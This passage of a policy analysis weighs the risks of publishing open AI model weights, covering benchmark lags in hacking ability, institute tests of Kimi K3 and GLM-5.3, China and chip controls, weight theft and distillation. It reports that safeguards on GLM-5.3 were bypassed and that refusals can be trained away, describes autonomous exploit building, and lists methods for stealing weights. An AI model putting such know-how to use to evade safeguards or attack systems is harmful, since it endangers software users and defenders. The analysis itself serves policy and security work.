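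Other measurements cover general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, used data from the testing organisation METR in its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The data show how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the day the weights of a model with the same score came out. The most recent figure for hacking comes from another Epoch AI analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

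| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
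| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | The best available | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag does not shrink steadily. By Raschka's measure it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Barry found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI found for that model's predecessor, though the two used different tests. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla also finds that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

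Raschka's figures give the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and the 29 days that passed by 3 December brought its lag to 93 days. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap between open-weight models and the best existing models is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

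Comparing a release with closed models also doesn't measure its marginal risk. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had been public for almost four weeks. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but in general ability it gave criminals little that they could not already download.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the hosted version before the weights were due and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, updating it in August. Moonshot released the weights on time (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It also released a technical report and three of its tools for training models, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi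 K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

The institutes found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed models. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards taking control through each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, but the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

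But criminals could not download the leading American models, so GLM-5.2 is a better baseline for marginal risk. The institutes called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. It scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on The Last Ones. Kimi K3, released about six weeks later, was therefore well behind the frontier but clearly ahead of anything hackers could already download. Two more advances of that size would each look small, but together they would close much of the gap to the frontier.

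The averages don't show that Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which no model had done until April. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody gives it initial access and tells it to. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The best closed models finished in six or seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3's lag behind closed models was about three months when measured by first success, but longer when measured by reliability.

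Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the safeguards of the American models they tested, so the scores compare the models' abilities. They called the assessment preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Two attempts to limit the damage

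Developers of open-weight models have begun to take some precautions. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a permissive licence. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier.

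In the invented case above, where a release adds two attacks a year, a two-week delay prevents less than a tenth of an attack. A delay that short is useful mainly if the partners find a serious problem and someone fixes it in time. It also sets a helpful precedent, because a company that has delayed one release for safety will find it harder to call such delays impractical.

GLM-5.3 may also add danger because more people can afford to run it. It has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, and would fit on a single server with eight H200 chips.

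In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and the comparison matters less than it seems to because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The more important finding is that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can also benefit from this ability.

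Their account does not quite match Barry's lag of six to seven months. That lag, counted back from the end of August, would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both can be right, because two models may share an ability without being equally good at it.

Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If that worked, the open-weight model closest to the frontier in general ability would be further behind in hacking, so its general score would overstate the danger. How long the reduction lasts depends on whether the model lacks the knowledge or has merely learned not to use it.

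### What a few months are worth

A company prevents fewer attacks by keeping its weights private when the lag is short. If a release adds two attacks a year, withholding the model for ten months prevents about 1.7 attacks, and withholding it for four months prevents about 0.7. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs, may be part of the reason the lag is short.

Defenders have only those same few months, which AISI calls preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models may act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If the lag falls from ten months to four, each remaining month is more valuable because defenders have less time to make urgent repairs.

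Delaying a single model by six months gives only six months of protection, but a standing rule that delayed every release by six months would keep the public's models permanently six months behind where they would otherwise be. Suppose that the success rate of attacks rises by two percentage points a year as models improve. The rule would keep the rate one point lower at any given time, which would prevent one successful attack a year if there were 100 attempts. The rule would have to bind the companies that are catching up as well as the leaders, or the delay would end whenever one of those companies released a comparable model.

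The best example of preparation time so far is the interval between Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in late August. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Users remain exposed to each of these flaws until they install a fix.

Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The model worked without human help, and Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). This was a controlled test and does not show that criminals have done the same. But it does mean that a public fix can now put users at risk until they install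 it, so software makers need to shorten that delay as well as find more flaws.

Some preparations will take longer than the lag. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, and most other organisations will need longer. If open-weight models took four to seven months from the December announcement to match the companies' unreleased models, they would catch up between April and July 2027. They may well take longer, since researchers count the lag from a model's public release and these models are still private.

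## Judging whether restriction holds back an authoritarian state

Keeping a model from a state for a few months has a different value than keeping it from a criminal for that long. Supporters of the rivalry argument mostly have China in mind, whose AI companies could build a comparable model themselves. How much China loses without an American model's weights depends on how soon those companies could do so, and on what its army and police could have done with the model in the meantime.

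### The argument and its authors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that AI systems far more capable than people will take over military research and complete decades of it in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but its opponents' technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

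The value of a lead therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI made military research ten times faster, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, and a six-month lead would equal five years. If AI only doubled the speed, a six-month lead would equal one year. Armies would also need time to manufacture new weapons, though Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed that up too.

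One objection is that a country with nuclear weapons can deter an attacker without matching its drones. Aschenbrenner thinks that a state with a lead of a couple of years in AI could find even the quietest submarines and disable its enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts that deterrence may still work but considers the stakes too high to rely on it. He adds that a state might dominate others through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

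Amodei also fears what such a state could do to its own people. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, some of whom refuse to carry out the worst orders. A government that had armed drones and could use a model to read everyone's messages would need far fewer such people.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed as a remedy a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei's primary concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its people very deeply. He ranks misuse, in the form of attacks by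 criminals and terrorists, second.

*The Hopium Wars*, by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, replies to the 2024 essay. Tegmark argues that if the West builds as fast as it can, China will do the same, and both will neglect safety. He expects the winner to lose control of its AI, since nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people. He proposes that each country, in its own interest, allow only AI that people can control, and that countries agree on common standards later.

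Aschenbrenner and Amodei draw the opposite conclusion from the same danger. Like Bostrom in 2017, they think only a clear leader can risk slowing down. Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough for a six-month pause, and Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that it would be rational for two evenly matched countries to keep pushing ahead. Their reasoning supports slowing China down better than it supports speeding America up, because a country that gains its lead by hurrying gets no safety benefit from it until it slows down.

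Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different strategy in 2025, in which the great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that comes close to giving one of them dominance. They would use nonproliferation, including tight control of chips, chiefly to keep powerful AI from terrorists, which every state has reason to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that the deterrence would slow progress but not halt it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. The strategy conflicts with Aschenbrenner's call to protect American laboratories against every foreign intelligence service, because better protection would leave China with more dangerous ways to deter the United States.

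Withholding weights also matters more for military superiority than for repression. Military superiority depends on how a state's models compare with its rivals', so even a short delay may matter. A government that wants to find dissidents only needs a model good enough for the job, and a model a year behind the frontier may well be good enough. Amodei himself says that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. A shortage of chips could limit such repression more than withholding weights would, because analysing the conversations of more than a billion people takes a great deal of computing power.

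### What a state gains from the weights

An army cannot safely send secret documents to a foreign company's servers, or build a weapon around a service that the company can shut off. With the weights, it can run the model on a network with no connection to the internet. It can also retrain the model on its own intelligence reports or surveillance records without the developer's knowledge.

*Geopolitical Considerations* (2024), by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists possible military uses of published models, including target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. It also says that foreign developers can study a published model's design to learn how to build their own. A think tank told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories had already done this with Meta's Llama models. A country that starts from an existing model can also spend the money it saves on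 training on something else.

This saving partly defeats controls on chips, because the state no longer needs chips to train the model, though it still needs them to run it. Each copy of Kimi K3 takes sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, so the state would need 160,000 chips to run 10,000 copies at once. A small number of copies may be enough to sort intelligence reports, but not for Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which billions of automated scientists and engineers do a century's research in a decade.

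NTIA concluded that nobody knew how much open models added to foreign military research. It also pointed out that state-backed hackers had used ChatGPT even though open models were available. OpenAI detected those hackers and cut them off.

### Military use so far

The best-known case of military use of an American open-weight model is ChatBIT. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on the tool, which they had built from Llama 2. According to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024), its purpose was to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) adds that ChatBIT outperformed comparable models in demonstrations.

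The researchers used a version with 13 billion weights, which was small even then and had been public for almost a year. The case shows that Chinese military researchers will use American weights if they can get them, regardless of the licence. It does not show that ChatBIT gave the army an ability it would otherwise have lacked, or that soldiers ever used it.

The more recent evidence deals more with Chinese models, and much of it comes from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the purchasing records the committees examined.

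| Date | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Llama 2 (American, open weights) | Research paper on ChatBIT |
| October 2024 | GLM (Chinese, open weights) | Purchase notice: models to run on a military office network, with local adaptation |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen (Chinese, open weights) | Purchase notice: servers for a command system |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek (Chinese, open weights) | Purchase notice: a training facility for computer attacks |
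| Reported July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic models (American, closed) | More than 80 papers and patents, many of which describe training smaller models on the American models' answers |

The purchase notice of July 2026 shows that the army wanted to buy a model that could support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", but the committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, most recently in August. From these visits the committees inferred, with moderate confidence, that Zhipu and the unit had a line of communication, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

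The last row of the table comes from a Reuters investigation, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). The American companies had kept the weights of these models private, but the researchers needed only the models' answers. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that they used the answers to train small, specialised models that run on local machines. Hosted access therefore gave them two of the main advantages of having weights, private use and military retraining.

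All this evidence comes from documents that outsiders could find. An army has good reason not to publish papers about its most valuable systems, so military use is probably more extensive than the evidence shows. Outsiders also don't know which models the army relies on most.

### Whether China needs American weights

Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so China does not need current American ones. Forbidding Amazon to publish Ergo, for example, would not have kept any important capability from the Chinese army.

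If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the best closed models, however, China would immediately have a model that could break into AISI's hardest simulated network. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so China might otherwise wait at least that long. China's army could use those months to break into foreign networks and leave hidden ways back in, which might remain after China's own models had caught up.

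In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes a case in which the gain would last much longer. If China obtained the weights of an American model that could do AI research by itself, it could use the model to build a better one, and that one to build another. China could then catch up from far behind, or even win. If models become this useful for research, the measured lag will understate the value of the weights.

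Estimates of how far behind China is vary widely. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders put the country roughly two years behind because it lacks computing power. Test scores suggest a gap of months. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that within a day of its release Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for building the visible parts of websites, though that is a narrow skill. Founders may also be considering what a company can train next and how many customers it can serve, which test scores don't measure.

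Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they kept their methods secret. The measured gap is much smaller. He would probably blame leaks. The House committees have a related explanation, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, withholding weights has not closed the main route by which American capabilities reach China. But *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also credits Chinese laboratories with their own advances in model design and training that are now standard across the industry.

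### Why Amodei puts chips first

In the July statement, Amodei says his main fear does not depend on whether an authoritarian state's models have open weights. The most dangerous one may be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, for drones, and to its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. Rules about publication would not affect such a model. But more powerful models take more computing power to train, and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so Amodei wants the United States to stop selling it powerful chips and the machines that make them. He says this would also reduce the danger of misuse, by hampering the training of models that American law cannot reach.

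His remark is about models that authoritarian states build for themselves, so it does not mean that an American company could safely publish its best model. Publishing it would give China the result of a training run that the chip controls are supposed to prevent.

The evidence that chips are China's tighter limit is fairly strong. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

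In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected electricity, rather than chips, to limit the largest data centres. He thought China could probably make enough chips within a few years, even with older manufacturing methods, and would then win by building power stations faster. So far China has had enough electricity but too few chips. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 that China was short of "key core technologies", according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025).

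The shortage also helps explain why Chinese companies publish their weights. Webster notes that they struggle to serve users while training their next models. If customers run a model on their own machines, the company needs fewer chips. Chinese openness is therefore partly a result of the controls, and companies may become less open as chips become easier to get. The shortage may already be starting to ease. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving an existing model is easier than training a new one at the frontier, so this does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for both.

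The main objection is that Chinese models have come close to the frontier despite the controls. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (August 2026) accepts that controls can gain time but argues that they no longer decide who leads. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promised the controls would stop Chinese progress. But a test score measures how well one copy of a model does a task, while military power may depend on how many copies a state can run and how quickly it can train the next model. China is probably much further behind on both than on test scores, where it trails by four to seven months.

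### Whether restriction would strengthen China

Opponents of restriction argue that it would lead most of the world's developers to use Chinese models. Few governments, universities or start-ups can train a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on a hosted one, so they build on whatever they can download. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and that people had made more than 200,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. USCC had counted just over 100,000 in March. The country that supplies these models can earn money from related services and influence technical standards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries.

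The think tank CNAS made the same case after the news about ChatBIT, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called for a law that could have stopped American companies from publishing weights. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) asked whether the world should rely on American AI or on increasingly capable open models from China. Chinese models took the lead even though the United States never banned open weights. Webster observes that American companies keep even their older models closed, and the House committees found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. A ban would put American open models further behind.

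How much of the market a restriction would give up to Chinese companies depends on where the limit is set. A rule against publishing anything as capable as Kimi K3 would shut American companies out of a market that Chinese ones could go on supplying. A rule that applied only to models well beyond anything already public would leave American companies free to compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They would lose the chance to win customers by publishing something much better, but that kind of release would also help the Chinese army most.

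It is also unclear how much power China gains when its models become popular. The chairmen of the House committees compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and which later cost taxpayers billions to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, and can usually replace it more easily than a telephone mast. The better reason for concern is the committees' finding that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Amodei dismisses the commercial argument for chip sales, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

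Restriction may also push China to become self-sufficient sooner. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. Cheung and Wang add that open-weight models give Chinese chipmakers something to design their products around. The usual reply is that China wants to be self-sufficient anyway, which Xi's 2025 speech supports, but controls could still speed up the process. Much therefore depends on timing. Amodei thinks that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for AI will very likely fall within those years. If he is right, China catching up afterwards matters little. If powerful AI takes twenty years to transform armies, the controls may help to create a strong competitor before they prevent anything.

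Shared dangers are a further reason for caution. Amodei says that the safety tests he wants before release would also have to cover China's models. He thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would hurt it too. Hedlin argues that such an agreement would be easier if both countries published frontier open-weight models, since each would then be giving up something similar. If only China published them, it could see an American safety proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty between closely matched rivals would collapse, and would rather have the United States set the rules from a strong lead.

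The Cold War offers some support for cooperation between rivals. As Hedlin notes, the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. It did so without sharing its bombs, so a country can deny a rival its most powerful models while offering it safety methods. Chip controls make it harder for the rival to see the offer as friendly, but both countries still have an interest in preventing a pandemic.

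China may become less open whatever America does. Cheung and Wang describe a tiered approach taking shape in Beijing, in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Draft Chinese export controls are consistent with this approach. If Beijing adopts it, developers abroad will not get China's best models even if America publishes nothing, which weakens the argument that American restriction cedes ground to China. It would also make the outcome Amodei fears, a model reserved for the Chinese state, more likely.

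### Who counts as authoritarian

Amodei worries about whoever combines access to AI, political power and a history of repression. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious danger, since China is second only to the United States in AI and already uses the technology for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, although he would arm their governments. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres but do not build frontier models come third, and AI companies, including his own, come last. This ranking is more careful than a division into good and bad countries.

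Others think the division flatters democracies. A critique of Amodei's essay in the magazine Current Affairs calls his view of international relations shockingly simplistic and objects that he was arming a government that had recently invaded another country. The Decoder reports that other critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Measures that one country considers defensive can also look aggressive to its rival and lead it to arm itself.

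Amodei answers that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and allow autonomous weapons only with great caution. But he admits that American law may not enforce these limits. The Constitution might allow the government to record conversations in public places on a huge scale, and AI could use the recordings to map citizens' loyalties. He proposes new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

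Aschenbrenner favours democracies because they can correct their mistakes, whereas a dictator with an obedient robot army might never lose power. This is a better reason than a claim to superior values, and people can check whether it applies to a particular government. A government deserves more trust with a powerful model if courts can stop it, voters can remove it and journalists can find out what it is doing. A democracy that weakens these protections has a weaker claim to be a safe gatekeeper, even if it still holds elections.

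The US government makes most of these decisions because the leading companies are American, and it does not always distinguish authoritarian states from democracies. Its June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models also applied to citizens of allied democracies. A rule based on nationality is easier to apply than one based on how a country is governed, but concern about authoritarian states cannot justify keeping a model from a hospital in Norway.

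### Secrecy about methods and limits on foreign staff

Aschenbrenner considers training methods even more urgent to protect than weights. He estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. A two-year lead over China in methods would therefore be worth having ten times as many chips, and a four-year lead a hundred times as many. He thinks export controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked methods would cancel out the controls' effect.

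He would limit each important method to the few dozen people who need its details, and would vet and monitor them closely. For the most advanced work, he wants government security clearances, secure rooms and less freedom to change employers. He accepts that this would slow research, but argues that a country is better off working at 90% of its former speed and keeping its discoveries than working at full speed and losing them all.

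Secrecy would widen the American lead if it worked and slowed American research by only 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China now learns of an American method after three months, and that secrecy would extend this to twelve. With the 10% slowdown, the American lead would grow from 3 months of progress at the old speed to 10.8. But China does research of its own. If secrecy cut American progress to 70% of its old speed while Chinese researchers advanced independently at 80% of the old American speed, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months every year.

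The loss of talent could make the slowdown that large. Just Security lists the ability to attract people from everywhere as one of America's main advantages, and questions whether the world's best engineers will still want to build companies there. Researchers who may not publish, talk to colleagues elsewhere or change jobs have reasons to work in another country, and those barred from the most interesting projects because of their nationality have even more reason to leave. Some will go to China and take their knowledge with them.

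Nationality is a poor guide to who will leak AI secrets. American prosecutors did charge a Chinese citizen in 2024 with stealing AI code from Google, but Aschenbrenner himself points out that a Chinese company could offer $100 million to anyone who knows the secrets. Checking individuals, with the same rules for everyone who knows a sensitive method, would address more of the risk than screening by nationality and drive away fewer people.

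Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent is the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 and 1940 urged his colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research from the Nazis. Most resisted at first, and secrecy came only just in time. Szilard was Hungarian, and Enrico Fermi, whose measurements were among the results Szilard wanted to protect, was Italian. A ban on foreign staff would have kept both out of the American bomb project.

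## Closing the ways around a restriction: theft, distillation and rented chips

Withholding a model's weights keeps its capabilities from a rival state only if the state cannot get them another way. The state's spies could steal the weights. Its companies could train a model on the withheld model's answers, or rent or smuggle the chips needed to build an equal one.

Closing one of these routes delays a rival more if the others are closed too. As an invented example, suppose a rival needs 12 months to match a new model unaided, or 5 months if it can learn from the model's answers, and has a 30% chance of stealing the weights at once. Withholding the weights then delays the rival by 3.5 months on average (70% of 5). Stopping only theft would raise the average delay to 5 months, and stopping only distillation would raise it to 8.4 months (70% of 12). Stopping both would raise it to 12 months,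 a gain of 8.5 months, which is more than the sum of the separate gains (1.5 + 4.9 = 6.4 months).

### Stealing the weights

The standard work on theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including cracking passwords, exploiting outdated software, bribing staff, placing a spy among job applicants and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

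RAND sorts attackers into five classes and defines the security level needed to stop each class and all weaker ones.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The experts scored how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They considered eight of the 38 methods feasible for states but out of reach for the first three classes, so a company that wants to stop states needs additional defences. The scores also understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

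AI companies don't publish the security level they have reached, according to *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimates that most are between levels 2 and 3. If so, they can keep out opportunists but cannot be sure of stopping an organised gang or a determined employee, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

States have large resources for stealing model weights. RAND cites a remark by a former FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. It also warns against judging a system's safety by what a break-in would cost, because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them for much less. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND's researchers thought nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

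The large size of a frontier model's weights gives defenders one advantage. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about three and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but if the company limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the copying would take two weeks and somebody might notice. Hardly anyone needs to copy the file, because staff and customers can send requests to the model through an interface that never lets them read the weights. A company can also keep fewer copies, and none on researchers' laptops, where the FAR.AI speaker says weights are sometimes still stored.

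Stopping a state's best effort would take much more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at requirements for level 5, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Completely isolating a model from the internet would help, but a company cannot do that while selling online access to the model. It could isolate a model that it uses only internally, which may be the one most worth stealing.

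Somebody also has to check that companies do what they promise. A later RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries found that a working system needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, inspections and penalties. A company's own statement that its weights are secure does not provide any of these.

RAND's scores date from 2024, before models could break into defended networks. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network cheaply and without human help. Smaller groups may therefore become able to carry out attacks that used to need a state's specialists, and defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer do so. Companies can use the same models to look for their own weaknesses, but they have to find them before attackers do.

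### Known thefts

RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports on the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Hackers have also gained access to source code at large technology companies. Those who broke into Google, in a case reported in 2010, were able to alter its code, and a group called Lapsus$ stole code from Microsoft in 2022.

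None of these cases shows a state taking the weights of a frontier model, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of this kind stay hidden for years. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep its use secret.

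A thief may also want the training techniques behind a model more than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to these techniques. A spy can learn some of them from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limiting outgoing traffic does little to protect them. The main defence the paper proposes, like Aschenbrenner's, is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Protection against the most capable states could also require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some of these measures would take years to prepare. Protecting this knowledge changes how researchers work, while a company can secure its weights without disrupting their work much.

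### How distillation works

Distillation requires no break-in. A developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher:

1. The developer collects or writes many questions about the skill it wants the student to learn, such as repairing faulty programs.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher and stores the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running each repaired program to see whether it works.
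4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability p, its error is −log p. For a probability of 1% the error is 4.6, and for 50% it is 0.7. Training changes the student's weights to make the total error smaller.

Without receiving the teacher's weights, the student ends up with different ones that produce similar answers, at least to the kinds of question in the training set.

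Distillation is cheap mainly because the teacher model can already produce good answers. Suppose a model learning by trial and error solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. It needs about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from, while a teacher that solves the problem half the time provides one in about two. The developer also avoids paying for the experiments that produced the teacher, but it still has to pretrain its own model or start from a published one, because a few million answers are not enough to teach a model language and general knowledge from scratch.

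A teacher model can also grade the student model's outputs, which is useful for tasks such as writing a report, where no program can check whether the answer is right.

### The accusations of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

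| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; marking of answers; harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

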